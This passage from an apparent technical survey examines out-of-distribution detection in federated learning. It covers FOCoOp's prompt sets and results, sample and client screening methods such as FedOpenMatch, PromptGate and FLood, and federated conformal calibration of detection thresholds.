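### FOCoOp's three sets of prompts

FOCoOp, a 2025 method, gives each client three sets of prompts. The global prompts, one for each known class, are exchanged with the server. The local prompts, also one per class, stay with the client and adapt to its own images. The client classifies images with a blend of global and local prompts. The third set contains OOD prompts, which should match none of the client's images. *PromptGate Client Adaptive Vision Language Gating for Open Set Federated Active Learning* (2026) makes the same division between global and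 local prompts.

FOCoOp takes a name for each OOD prompt from WordNet, a large database of English words. It compares the text vectors of candidate names with those of the known classes and keeps the least similar names, 100 in the main experiments. If the known classes are pets and vehicles, "glacier" might qualify. This idea comes from NegLabel, a centralised method. Client A needs no outlier images for this, only the federation's list of class names.

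The client then trains the prompts on its own images. Write $S(x,t) = e^{s(x,t)/\tau}$ for the match between an image and a prompt, $t_c$ for the blended prompt of class $c$, and $t^o_u$ for the OOD prompts. The client computes two probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{S(x,t_c)}{\sum_j S(x,t_j) + \sum_u S(x,t^o_u)}, \qquad q(x) = \frac{\sum_j S(x,t_j)}{\sum_j S(x,t_j) + \sum_u S(x,t^o_u)}$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $q(x)$ is the probability that it belongs to any known class. The loss is $-\log p_y(x) - \log q(x)$. Suppose a dog picture has a match of 6 with "dog", 2 with the other known classes together and 2 with all the OOD prompts together. Then $p$ is 0.6, $q$ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.73. If training halves the match with the OOD prompts, the loss drops to 0.52.

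Liao and colleagues used eight images per class, and many different prompts can fit so few images. FOCoOp therefore trains against a worst case. The client makes small random changes to its global prompts and adjusts those changes to raise the loss, with a penalty for moving far from the original:

$$\max_{\hat t}\; L(\hat t) - \kappa\, d(\hat t, t)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $d$ is the distance between the changed prompt and the original, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty. The client does the same with the OOD prompts, for which the worst case is resembling the client's own images. It then updates the prompts to lower the loss for these altered versions. This should keep the known classes and the OOD prompts apart even if the prompts shift a little.

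### Correcting OOD prompts on the server

If a client has no truck images, one of its OOD prompts can end up describing trucks, even though other clients hold truck images as in-distribution data. Training on all the clients' data together would push the prompt away from trucks, so this fault arises only because different clients hold different classes. The server has no images, but it can compare one client's OOD prompts with what other clients have learned about their classes.

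First the server averages the global prompts class by class, weighting each client by its number of images in that class, so a client with no truck images does not affect the truck prompt. The server then pools all the OOD prompts and matches them to the global prompts by optimal transport, which FedPD uses to align channels. Each global prompt sends out the same amount of mass, with a larger penalty for sending it farther. The OOD prompts may receive unequal amounts, so those close to a known class tend to receive the most.

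The server treats the OOD prompts that receive the most mass as descriptions of known classes. It moves them to the known side by blending them into the matching global prompts:

$$t^g_c \leftarrow \beta\, t^g_c + (1-\beta)\,\tilde t_c$$

Here $\tilde t_c$ is the mixture of OOD prompts matched to class $c$. Suppose prompts were single numbers, with the truck prompt at 10 and two of client A's OOD prompts at 9 and 30. With β = 0.9, the truck prompt moves to 9.9, and the prompt at 9 no longer counts as OOD, but the one at 30 still does. At the end of the round, the server sends the clients the updated global prompts and the 100 OOD prompts that received the least mass.

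This rule could also discard useful OOD prompts. The server can't distinguish another client's class from an unknown class that resembles a known one. A good OOD prompt for a new lung disease might lie close to the pneumonia prompt, and the server could then merge it into pneumonia. FOCoOp's tests use textures, scenes and nature photographs as unknowns, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

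### FOCoOp's results

Liao and colleagues compared FOCoOp with PromptFL and with FedOTP, which gives each client a global and a local prompt but has no dedicated detection method. They also built federated versions of three centralised detectors. LoCoOp treats the parts of a training image that don't show its class, such as the background, as outliers. GalLoP learns several prompts, using both the whole image and its details, and leaves some out at random during training to keep them diverse. LAPT generates its prompts automatically.

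In the main test, ten clients shared CIFAR-100 with no class in common, the unknown images were textures, and MCM was the detection score.

| Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 84.5 | 68.3 |
| FedLAPT | 82.4 | 67.5 |
| FedLoCoOp | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| FedGalLoP | 41.5 | 89.6 |
| FedOTP | 38.2 | 87.6 |
| FOCoOp without the server step | 37.0 | 87.5 |
| FOCoOp without the client's worst-case training | 27.3 | 93.1 |
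| FOCoOp | 19.5 | 95.4 |

Local prompts seem to account for much of the difference. FedOTP had a lower FPR95 than all three adapted detectors, and FOCoOp without its server step was barely better than FedOTP. Each client tests on its own classes, which favours methods that adapt to those classes.

The server step cut FPR95 by 17.5 points, more than the client's worst-case training did. But this test can't show whether the step fixed the fault it addresses, since no client had to accept images of another client's classes. The gain may come from the step's other effect, giving every client OOD prompts far from all the known classes. The experiment removed the whole step, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

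FOCoOp also led on three other sets of unknown images, by 12 to 26 points of FPR95. The size of its lead on textures is slightly uncertain because an appendix table gives a different FPR95 for FOCoOp, 16.0%, in what appears to be the same test, with the competitors' figures unchanged.

The methods differed less when clients shared some classes. The next table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100 with Dirichlet splits, again with textures as the unknowns.

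| Method | α = 0.1 (%) | α = 0.5 (%) | α = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 76.6 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| FedLoCoOp | 76.8 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| FedGalLoP | 60.7 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| FOCoOp without the server step | 54.0 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| FOCoOp | 46.6 | 54.3 | 51.0 |

Here the server step gained 3.6 to 7.4 points. It helped most when no two clients shared a class, which fits its purpose. Even so, FOCoOp accepted about half of the textures at every α. On the same known classes, FOOGD, which doesn't use CLIP, had a lower FPR95 at α = 0.1 and a higher one at α = 0.5 and 5. FOOGD's unknown images were cropped scenes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that CLIP makes the problem easy.

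FedLoCoOp's detection was almost as poor at α = 5 as when clients had entirely separate classes, and FedLAPT's FPR95 stayed above 80% throughout. Liao and colleagues write that uneven data hinder the adapted detectors, but this doesn't explain FedLoCoOp's weak detection.

FOCoOp mostly performed best on five smaller datasets, again split so that no clients shared a class. The exception was OxfordPets, which contains cat and dog breeds, where FedGalLoP had an FPR95 of 1.7% and FOCoOp 5.5%. Performance also depended on the pretrained model. On TinyImageNet, replacing CLIP's image encoder with a smaller one raised FOCoOp's FPR95 from 21.7% to 53.5%, only 4 points lower than that of PromptFolio, another method with global and local prompts.

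None of these comparisons includes untuned CLIP with MCM as a simple baseline. Without it, it is unclear how much of FOCoOp's performance comes from federated training, or whether the tuning behind PromptFL's 84.5% made CLIP worse.

### Adapters and language models

Prompts may not be the best thing for clients to share. Singha and colleagues also tested LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights. On CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, LoRA reached 83.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 6.7%, compared with 72.4% and 9.3% for PromptFL. AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable layers called adapters, did nearly as well as LoRA. VeRA, a more compact variant of LoRA, had a higher calibration error than PromptFL, so changing the encoders doesn't always improve calibration.

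Singha and colleagues point out that adjusting a prompt moves a class's text vector directly. Disagreements between clients can then change the gaps between class scores, and therefore the model's confidence. In another of their tests, which held some classes out of training, FedOTP's accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 83.0% for PromptFL and 86.3% for LoRA. A local prompt that works well on a client's own classes may therefore work poorly for trucks at client A.

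Later work reports similar trade-offs. *FedRAPP* (2026), which tunes prompts after deployment, tested an existing method with class-specific prompts. That method worked best when clients with different classes shared nothing, and every way of averaging its prompts made it much worse. *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026), on satellite and aerial images, notes that prompt tuning leaves the encoders unchanged, so it may adapt too little when images differ greatly. Full fine-tuning is more flexible but can drift under uneven data, and LoRA may be more stable. These comparisons concern accuracy and calibration, so LoRA's advantage may not carry over to detection.

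Research on language models has mostly studied unfamiliar inputs separately from federated learning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes using LoRA weights to detect unfamiliar text after fine-tuning. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also examines LoRA weights, in its case from a federation's clients, but to look for malicious clients.

### Has CLIP already seen the unknown classes?

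CLIP may have learned a class in pretraining even if the class is globally unseen, meaning that no client has examples of it. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that most tests use common objects and therefore overlap with what CLIP has learned. A detector that compares images with the names of possible unknown classes may only be recognising classes from pretraining. This could be true of FOCoOp, which uses names from WordNet, because WordNet contains words for many everyday scenes and species.

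Testing CLIP on classes it may have seen in pretraining is fair under the 2022 definition, which defines OOD by the class names in the task rather than by the pretraining data. This prior exposure also matters little for a car that meets an animal its federation never labelled, because what CLIP learned about that animal would be just as useful on the road. It does matter when the results are used as evidence about things that nobody has photographed or named, such as a new disease or manufacturing fault.

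### When names don't help

CLIP can perform poorly on specialised images even when their classes have names. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed food and other small objects in an industrial sorting machine. On a task with seven kinds of almond product, untuned CLIP classified only 20.3% of images correctly, and better-worded prompts raised this to 34.7%. An ordinary network trained on the almond images reached 95.5%.

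MCM's average AUROC on this task was 27.7%, so it usually rated a random unknown object as more like an almond product than a real almond product. GalLoP, which learns from a few known images, reached 75.6%. On a small network trained from scratch without CLIP, MSP reached 66.6% and the nearest-neighbour score reached 88.2%. Sharing a bank of features could therefore be more useful to a federation of factories than sharing prompts.

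Models pretrained on medical images and text have a related weakness. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested them on diagnoses missing from the list of known classes. In one task, the known classes were healthy lungs and pneumonia, and the unknown class was Covid-19 pneumonia. Across three models, MCM's AUROC on unseen diagnoses was 54% to 56%, close to chance. CoOp reached 67% to 76% after training on 50 images per class, but in a federation those images would come from clients with unevenly distributed data.

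More detailed prompts can partly replace training. When Ju and colleagues added details such as scan type and lesion appearance to the prompts, MCM's score rose to between 63% and 71% without training. For one model, though, the new prompts lowered AUROC on ordinary photographs from 62.9% to 35.1%. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds visual detail at several scales to separate unknown diseases from known ones that look similar.

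*Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) extends the use of descriptions by recognising individual radiological findings and using published guidelines to work out which disease they indicate, including diseases absent from its training. Hospitals could share a vocabulary of findings even if they had seen different diseases. The guidelines would not cover a disease that is too new, but a combination of findings that matches no disease in them could prompt a doctor to investigate.

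## Can detection scores decide which samples and clients to train on?

Federations could use detection scores to choose training data as well as to check inputs after training. Hospitals usually hold many more unlabelled scans than labelled ones, and some of the unlabelled scans show the wrong body part or a disease outside the list of known classes. Because the scans are private, nobody can inspect them centrally, so each client needs a model to select which ones to use. A low score could mean that a scan is useless, or that it shows pneumonia in a kind of patient who is rare in the training data, such as a child. The federation may need a scan of that patient more than another typical one.

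### Unknown classes in unlabelled data

The 2026 method *FedOpenMatch* is for federations in which the server has a small labelled dataset and the clients have only unlabelled images, an arrangement that *CATCHFed* (2025) also uses and calls "label-at-server". Clients in such federations can train on pseudo-labels, which the model itself predicts. If the server's labels cover cats, dogs, trucks and ships, but one client also has frogs, the model might label the frogs as cats, and training on those labels would make it more confident in the mistake.

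*FedOpenMatch* screens the images with one-vs-all detectors, as the earlier centralised method *OpenMatch* (2021) did. Each known class has its own detector, a small classifier with a yes-or-no output. The main classifier picks a class for the image, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. If the main classifier picks "cat" for a frog, the cat detector can still reject it.

At the start of each round, a client labels its images with the global model. It keeps those labels fixed while it trains, so errors in the local model can't feed back into them. The main classifier trains only on confidently labelled images that the detector accepts. The server then combines the clients' models and trains the result on its own labelled data.

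The detectors and the main classifier share a feature extractor, but their training changes the features in conflicting ways. FedOpenMatch therefore stops the detectors' gradients before they reach the extractor, so the detectors learn from the features without changing them.

Each detector also has far more negative examples than positive ones. With 80 equally common classes, 79 of every 80 labelled images are negatives for the cat detector, so it could be right 98.75% of the time by always answering no. Clients would then throw away most of their useful images. Logit adjustment counters this by changing the two logits of each detector during training:

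$$\tilde q_{\text{no}} = q_{\text{no}} + \omega \log\frac{K-1}{K}, \qquad \tilde q_{\text{yes}} = q_{\text{yes}} + \omega \log\frac{1}{K}$$

With $K = 80$ classes and $\omega = 1$, this lowers the "yes" logit by 4.38 and the "no" logit by 0.01. Training has to raise the "yes" logit to compensate, so a detector that later uses the unadjusted logits accepts more images. A further loss penalises differences between the logits for lightly and heavily altered copies of the same image, which lets images without a usable label contribute to training.

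A third-party summary of *FedOpenMatch* gives the following balanced accuracies on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.3. The other two methods are centralised methods adapted to federated learning. The number of labels is apparently per class.

| Method | 80 known classes, 10 labels (%) | 80 known classes, 25 labels (%) | 50 known classes, 10 labels (%) | 50 known classes, 25 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
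| IOMatch | 28.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 49.5 |
| FedOpenMatch | 39.0 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 59.0 |

Balanced accuracy is normally the average accuracy over classes, with "unknown" counted as one more class. With 50 known classes, OpenMatch scored 2.0%, which is what a model that rejected every image would score under this definition (1/51). If the measure is calculated this way here, detecting outliers accounts for only about 1% to 2% of the score, and the figures mostly measure how many known images the model accepts and labels correctly.

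An ablation at α = 0.1, with 80 known classes and 25 labels, fits this reading. Gradient stopping and logit adjustment together raised accuracy from 34.8% to 43.7% when the test included unknown classes, but left it at about 46% when the test had only known classes. These two changes therefore seem to help mainly by keeping the detectors from rejecting images of known classes. The consistency loss added 4 to 5 points on both tests.

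Averages like these don't show which known images the detectors still reject. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* that aggressive filtering in centralised training can discard informative but difficult images of known classes. Keeping suspicious images can also do harm, because wrong pseudo-labels can push training against the correct labels.

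### Screening images before experts label them

Experts can label only a few of a hospital's images, so active learning uses a model to choose the most informative ones. Many selection rules choose images the model is uncertain about, which are often artefacts or other useless images. *PromptGate* (Nesturi, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues, 2026) first filters the images with BiomedCLIP, a medical model similar to CLIP, using one prompt for each known class and one for everything else. An image passes if its closest prompt is that of a known class, so the filter needs no threshold.

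The prompts are then trained on the experts' labels, including "none of these". Each prompt has eight vectors that the server averages and eight that stay with the client. The experiments used skin images from four hospitals and mammograms from four scanners. Unwanted images were added to the skin images until they made up about a third of each pool, while the mammograms already contained artefacts. The table gives averages over six selection rules after the last round of labelling. Purity is the share of wanted images, and accuracy gives each known class equal weight.

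| Filter | Skin, purity (%) | Skin, accuracy (%) | Mammograms, purity (%) | Mammograms, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 57.8 | 87.9 | 56.6 |
| BiomedCLIP without tuning | 74.3 | 57.3 | 88.0 | 56.4 |
| PromptGate, shared and local vectors | 96.5 | 59.4 | 90.5 | 56.8 |
| PromptGate, local vectors only | 96.8 | 60.3 | 90.7 | 56.6 |
| Perfect filter | 100 | 61.9 | 100 | 56.7 |

The paper's abstract reports purity above 95%, which holds for the skin images but not for the mammograms. Even a perfect filter would have raised accuracy on the mammograms by only 0.1 points, so the benefit there is mostly that experts save time. Purely local prompts worked about as well as shared ones, which suggests that the filter gains little from federation.

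Nesturi and colleagues write that the filter discards a negligible number of wanted images but give no figure. In their tests on skin images, the filter with shared and local vectors caught 98.2% of unwanted images and separated wanted from unwanted images correctly 99.6% of the time. These results suggest that it rejected less than 0.5% of wanted images at each hospital. But the filter could reject every image of a rare lesion type that makes up 0.3% of the images without changing that estimate much. Experts never see the rejected images, so their labels can't correct the mistake. Nesturi and colleagues suggest sampling from the rejected images in future work.

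The unwanted mammograms include those showing breast implants, which appear in 5.9% of test images from one scanner and 4.1% from another, so a filter that works as intended would exclude some women from training. The unwanted skin images come from DDI and Fitzpatrick17k, two collections built to test models on a wide range of skin tones. These are ordinary photographs, while the wanted images are close-ups taken with a dermatoscope, so the filter may only be recognising the type of camera. The experiments don't show how it treats close-ups of darker skin.

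### Giving unfamiliar samples more weight

FLood uses detection scores in the opposite way. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Dual-Weighting Framework for Federated Learning via Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that a client's low-scoring samples are the ones the model most needs to learn. For each batch, the client computes a detection score $S(x)$, by default the negative energy, and sets a threshold $\tau$ at the $q$-th percentile. In round $t$, each sample's loss gets the weight

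$$m_t(x) = \begin{cases} \lambda_t & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \\ 1 & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lambda_t = a\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

In the main experiments, $a$ is 200 and $T$ is 1,000, so the weight rises from 0 to 400 over the first 1,000 rounds and then stays there. The weight is below 1 for about the first 30 rounds, and during that time unfamiliar samples count less than familiar ones. This limits the harm from unreliable early scores.

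With $q = 70$ and 50 samples per batch, the formula gives the large weight to 35 samples, but Ling and colleagues' discussion of small values of $q$ implies that only 15 get it. Either way, at full strength the low-scoring samples receive over 99% of the total weight. The method doesn't divide the loss by the total weight, so every training step becomes much larger. Part of any improvement could come from these larger steps, and the experiments don't include a version that gives all samples the same large weight.

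After local training, client $c$ sends the server its average score $\phi_c$ along with its model and its sample count $n_c$. The server weights the models by

$$p_c = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(n_c) + \alpha_s\,\mathrm{Norm}(\phi_c)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is 0.5 and is unrelated to the Dirichlet α. Suppose Norm means dividing by the total, and three hospitals have 600, 300 and 100 scans with average scores of 10, 10 and 5. The weights are then 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. With equal scores the smallest hospital would get 0.18, so its low confidence reduces its weight by about a quarter. Its weight is still above the 0.10 it would get from FedAvg, because the scores are more even than the sample counts.

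Ling and colleagues describe $\phi_c$ as a sign of how well a client's data match the federation's, but the client computes it with the model it has just trained on its own data. A client with few classes can become very confident about them, so its score may be high because its dataset is narrow. Scoring the data with the global model would test fit better, though it would also penalise rare populations more directly.

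The accuracy tests used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each of 2,000 rounds.

| Data | α | FedAvg (%) | Best other method (%) | FLood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 72.8 | 75.8 (FedDisco) | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 (FedMR) | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.8 | 91.9 (SCAFFOLD) | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 65.5 | 67.7 (FedMR) | 71.0 |
| House numbers | 0.1 | 86.5 | 92.9 (FedMR) | 94.5 |

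FLood helped most when clients were very uneven, and nearly all of the gain came from weighting samples. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, sample weighting alone reached 82.7%, while the server's weighting alone reached 74.5%, only 1.7 points above FedAvg. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of FedAvg's accuracy between rounds, which was 6 points. The strength of the weighting matters at the extremes, since accuracy was 83.6% with a maximum weight of 20 but 41.5% with a maximum of 1,200. The choice of score matters too, since one variant of ASH reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance.

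In these experiments, Ling and colleagues measured classification accuracy, not whether the model rejects unknown inputs. They also used standard datasets without added junk. A frog image mislabelled as a cat could get a low score too, and FLood would multiply its influence by up to 400.

Other methods also involve a choice between emphasising difficult data and ignoring faulty data. *FedTilt* (2025) uses adjustable settings, where positive values magnify the effect of outliers and negative values suppress it. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) trains for the worst plausible mix of data. Because that mix can include contaminated data, the method adds a separate score for suspected outliers, which has to distinguish rare patients from bad scans.

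### When a legitimate client looks like an outlier

A server can also screen whole clients. Suppose four hospitals treat adults and a fifth treats children. After local training, one model weight is 0.2 at each adult hospital and 0.9 at the children's hospital. The average is 0.34, but the median is 0.2, the same as it would be without the children's hospital.

Some servers use medians to limit the influence of faulty or malicious clients. *LEAN* (2026) calls such rules brittle when honest clients have different data and avoids the problem by assuming all clients are honest. The impact statement in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives.

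Rules that explicitly flag clients have the same difficulty. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) compares clients' weights after the second round and flags any client whose divergence is in the top tenth in at least four repetitions. Some client is always in the top tenth, even if all are healthy. Requiring repetition protects clients that land there by chance, but the children's hospital could land there every time. In *FairEquityFL*, Islam and colleagues (2025) temporarily suspend suspicious clients, accepting less equal participation in return for better performance and security.

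The published results show little about how such clients fare. Ling and colleagues give no accuracy for individual clients, so accuracy could have fallen at a few of them even though FLood's average is higher. Nesturi and colleagues list some results by hospital but none by patient group.

### What a model's internal patterns can reveal

A server could instead look at how local training changes the way a model groups images. Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, run each client's model on the same 128 probe images. For every image, each hidden unit is either on or off. In a layer with $n$ units, the affinity of two images is

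$$K(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of units that differ}}{n}$$

If two images produce the patterns 1100 and 1000, they differ in one of four units and have an affinity of 0.75. If local training changes the patterns to 1100 and 0011, the affinity drops to 0. The divergence $D_c$ adds up such changes over all pairs of images and all layers, with less weight on deep layers if earlier ones already differ. $D_c$ doesn't depend on the order of the units, so it avoids the alignment problem that arises when a server compares weights directly.

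The server then compares each client with the typical one:

$$z_c = \frac{D_c - \mathrm{median}(D)}{\mathrm{MAD}(D)}$$

MAD is the median distance from the median. If five clients have divergences of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, the median is 12 and the MAD is 1, so the last client has a $z$ of 18.

In the main test, Pérez-Corral and colleagues corrupted the images of one of ten clients at α = 1, using changes such as noise, rotation or blur. That client stood out clearly across rounds on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10. But in a separate test at α = 0.1, some clients deviated persistently even without corruption. The researchers didn't test a corrupted client at that level of skew or report a false alarm rate. Their experiments therefore show that the measure can find an unusual client among fairly similar ones, but not that it can distinguish corrupted data from data that are merely rare.

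The probe images may also miss small groups of patients. If children make up 1% of the federation's patients, a random set of 128 images has a 28% chance of including no children. The server may also have difficulty getting these images if all clients keep their data private.

*FedPCA* (2025) uses labels as well as features, comparing each client's loss with how widely its features spread. It treats a high loss with a narrow spread as a sign of rare data, and a loss that is unexpectedly high for the spread as a sign of wrong labels. One version then drops all the data from any client flagged as mislabelled. The distinction is useful, but a children's hospital with many different diseases could have both a high loss and a wide spread, and the method might mistake its data for mislabelled data. The method also can't be applied directly to clients without labels.

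A flagged client doesn't have to be excluded. A hospital, for example, can inspect its own scans without sharing them, and its staff would know whether a scanner is faulty or the patients are children. Unfamiliar data can also be a reason to extend the model. In *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning*, once a client's detector signals a new task, a server estimates how many new classes the task contains, and the federation learns them.

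## How can a threshold be set without pooled validation data?

AUROC doesn't require a threshold, and researchers set the FPR95 threshold using the ID images in the test set. A hospital has to set its threshold before patients arrive, using ID samples held out from training. In a federation, each client has only some of those samples and can't share them with the others.

### One threshold or one per client

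Suppose clients A and B hold equal amounts of data and use the same detector, with higher scores meaning more ID-like. All scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1. ID scores have a mean of 5 at A and 3 at B, perhaps because the clients' classes or scanners differ, while OOD scores have a mean of 1 at both. The AUROC is then 99.8% at A and 92.1% at B.

To accept 95% of ID inputs, the federation could choose one global threshold for all the data, or each client could choose its own.

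| Choice | Client | Threshold | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | A | 1.72 | 0.05% | 24% |
| Global | B | 1.72 | 10% | 24% |
| Separate | A | 3.36 | 5% | 1% |
| Separate | B | 1.36 | 5% | 36% |

With the global threshold, both clients miss the same share of outliers, but nearly all the false alarms (ID inputs wrongly rejected) occur at B. With separate thresholds, both clients have the same false alarm rate, but B misses over a third of outliers. No pair of thresholds can equalise both rates at a 5% false alarm rate, because B's ID scores overlap more with the OOD scores.

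If both clients receive the same number of OOD inputs, separate thresholds accept 19% of them overall, compared with 24% for the global threshold. Thresholds of about 2.8 at A and 1.6 at B would accept only 15%, with the same total number of false alarms. But finding those thresholds requires knowing how OOD inputs will score, which nobody knows in advance.

A global threshold can make small clients reject far more of their normal inputs. If A had nine times as much data as B, the global threshold would rise to 2.73. B would reject 39% of its normal inputs, although the federation as a whole would still reject only 5%.

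The choice also depends on whose classes count as known. A's separate threshold of 3.36 has a 64% chance of rejecting an ordinary input from B. The rejection is a mistake if A should recognise B's classes, and A can't detect the mistake from its own ID samples.

### Why a 5% error level needs 19 samples

In practice, clients don't know their score distributions and must estimate thresholds from samples. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee that holds for any distribution. It assumes only that a new ID input is exchangeable with the calibration samples, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are independent draws from one distribution. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n$ calibration scores $S_i$ and itself. The client computes a p-value,

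$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and rejects the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$. (Here $\alpha$ is the error level, not the Dirichlet parameter.) The probability of rejecting an ID input is at most $\alpha$.

A detector with a 5% error level needs at least 19 calibration samples to reject any input. With 19, an input that scores below all of them has a p-value of 1/20, or 5%, so the detector rejects it. With 18, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is too high to reject anything. A 1% level needs at least 99 samples.

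The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a single client's detector can still reject more ID inputs than the guaranteed rate. The chance that it rejects more than 10% of them is 14% with 19 calibration samples and below 1% with 199.

Screening many inputs can take far more calibration data. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) describes how to combine conformal p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. To flag ten inputs out of 1,000 while limiting that share to 5%, the procedure needs ten p-values no larger than 10/1,000 × 5%, or 0.0005. P-values that small require at least 1,999 calibration samples, more than many clients have.

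The calibration samples must also be separate from the training data. *GCA* (2026), a federated anomaly detector, sets each client's threshold at a percentile of its errors on training data. Models usually fit their training data better than new data, so a threshold chosen this way can cause more false alarms than intended.

### Pooling scores without pooling samples

Research on federated calibration mostly concerns conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels instead of one label. It gives each candidate label a nonconformity score, which is higher for a worse fit, and keeps the labels that score below a threshold. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the right label. If the nonconformity score is the negative detection score, it is the same for every label, so the threshold keeps either all labels or none. Coverage then equals the share of ID inputs that the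 detector accepts. The coverage guarantees therefore also apply to detection, although the experiments below measured label sets and not the rejection of unknown inputs.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023) combined summaries of the clients' scores in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2023) had each client send only one number in *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction*. Plassier, Makni and colleagues (2023) corrected for different class mixes in *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift*. Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) aimed their method at groups in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, and Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026) aimed theirs at individual clients in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*.

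| Method | Assumption | What clients send | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Each new input comes from one of the clients, with larger clients more likely | A compressed summary of their scores | At least 1 − α for the mixture of clients, minus a compression error |
| Humbert and colleagues | Scores have the same distribution at every client | One score each | At least 1 − α |
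| Plassier and colleagues | Each class looks the same everywhere, but class shares differ | Noisy class counts and repeated noisy threshold updates | About 1 − α for a chosen client |
| Wen and colleagues | New inputs come from a known mixture of clients | A score summary for each combination of groups | At least 1 − α for every listed group, minus a compression error |
| Vejling and colleagues | Inputs differ between clients, but labels depend on them in the same way | Quantiles of weighted scores | 1 − α for a chosen client as calibration sets grow, if the weights are exact |

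In the method of Lu and colleagues, each client groups its scores into small clusters and sends the average and size of each. This summary, called a T-Digest, has its smallest clusters at the extremes, where thresholds usually lie. The server merges the summaries and reads off a threshold. To allow for differences between clients, it sets the threshold lower than it would if all the samples came from one distribution. With ten clients of 199 samples each and an error level of 5%, it would use roughly the 91st lowest of the 1,990 detection scores instead of the 99th.

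If the scores are exact and have no ties, coverage with $K$ clients and $N$ total samples is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+K/(N+K)$. For the ten clients, that is 95% to 95.5%. With 19 samples per client, it would be 95% to 100%, so the detector might reject almost nothing. With fewer than 19 per client on average, the method can't set a useful threshold at the 5% level.

Averaging the clients' thresholds doesn't work. In the two-client example, averaging 3.36 and 1.36 gives a threshold of 2.36, which would reject 13% of all ID inputs instead of the intended 5%. On a skin image dataset, Lu and colleagues found that averaging gave the wrong coverage at some error levels, while T-Digest closely matched a threshold computed from pooled scores.

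A client could also shift the threshold by sending false scores. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) address this problem.

The method of Humbert and colleagues works even when no client has 19 samples. If two clients have ten samples each, both send their lowest detection score, and the server uses the lower one as the threshold. This is the lowest of all 20 scores, so a new ID input has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of falling below it. With more data, each client sends the score at a chosen rank among its own scores, and the server sorts the scores it receives and uses the one at a second chosen rank as the threshold. The server can choose both ranks in advance because they depend only on the error level and the numbers of clients and samples.

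This calculation assumes that all clients' scores follow the same distribution. Humbert and colleagues bound the coverage lost when the distributions differ, but the bound depends on those distributions, which are unknown. A follow-up, *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (2024), also studies coverage for a fixed calibration set instead of average coverage over many sets.

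### Correcting for differences between clients

Plassier and colleagues handle label skew by weighting scores by class. If tuberculosis makes up 40% of one hospital's scans but 10% of the federation's calibration data, the server gives each tuberculosis score a weight of four when it sets that hospital's threshold. A hospital with few samples can then use other hospitals' tuberculosis scans, provided that the scores for these scans follow the same distribution at every hospital. Under feature shift, the distributions may differ, and class weights can't correct the difference.

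In their CIFAR-10 test, the target client had only 50 calibration samples, and over half of its images belonged to one class. The weighted threshold gave coverage closer to the 90% target than either a purely local threshold or an unweighted global one. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to more general differences between clients.

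Vejling and colleagues correct for differences in the inputs themselves. For every other client, the federation trains a classifier to tell that client's inputs from the target client's. If the classifier gives an input a probability $g$ of coming from the target client, that input's score gets the weight $g/(1-g)$. An input with $g = 0.8$ counts four times as much as one with $g = 0.5$.

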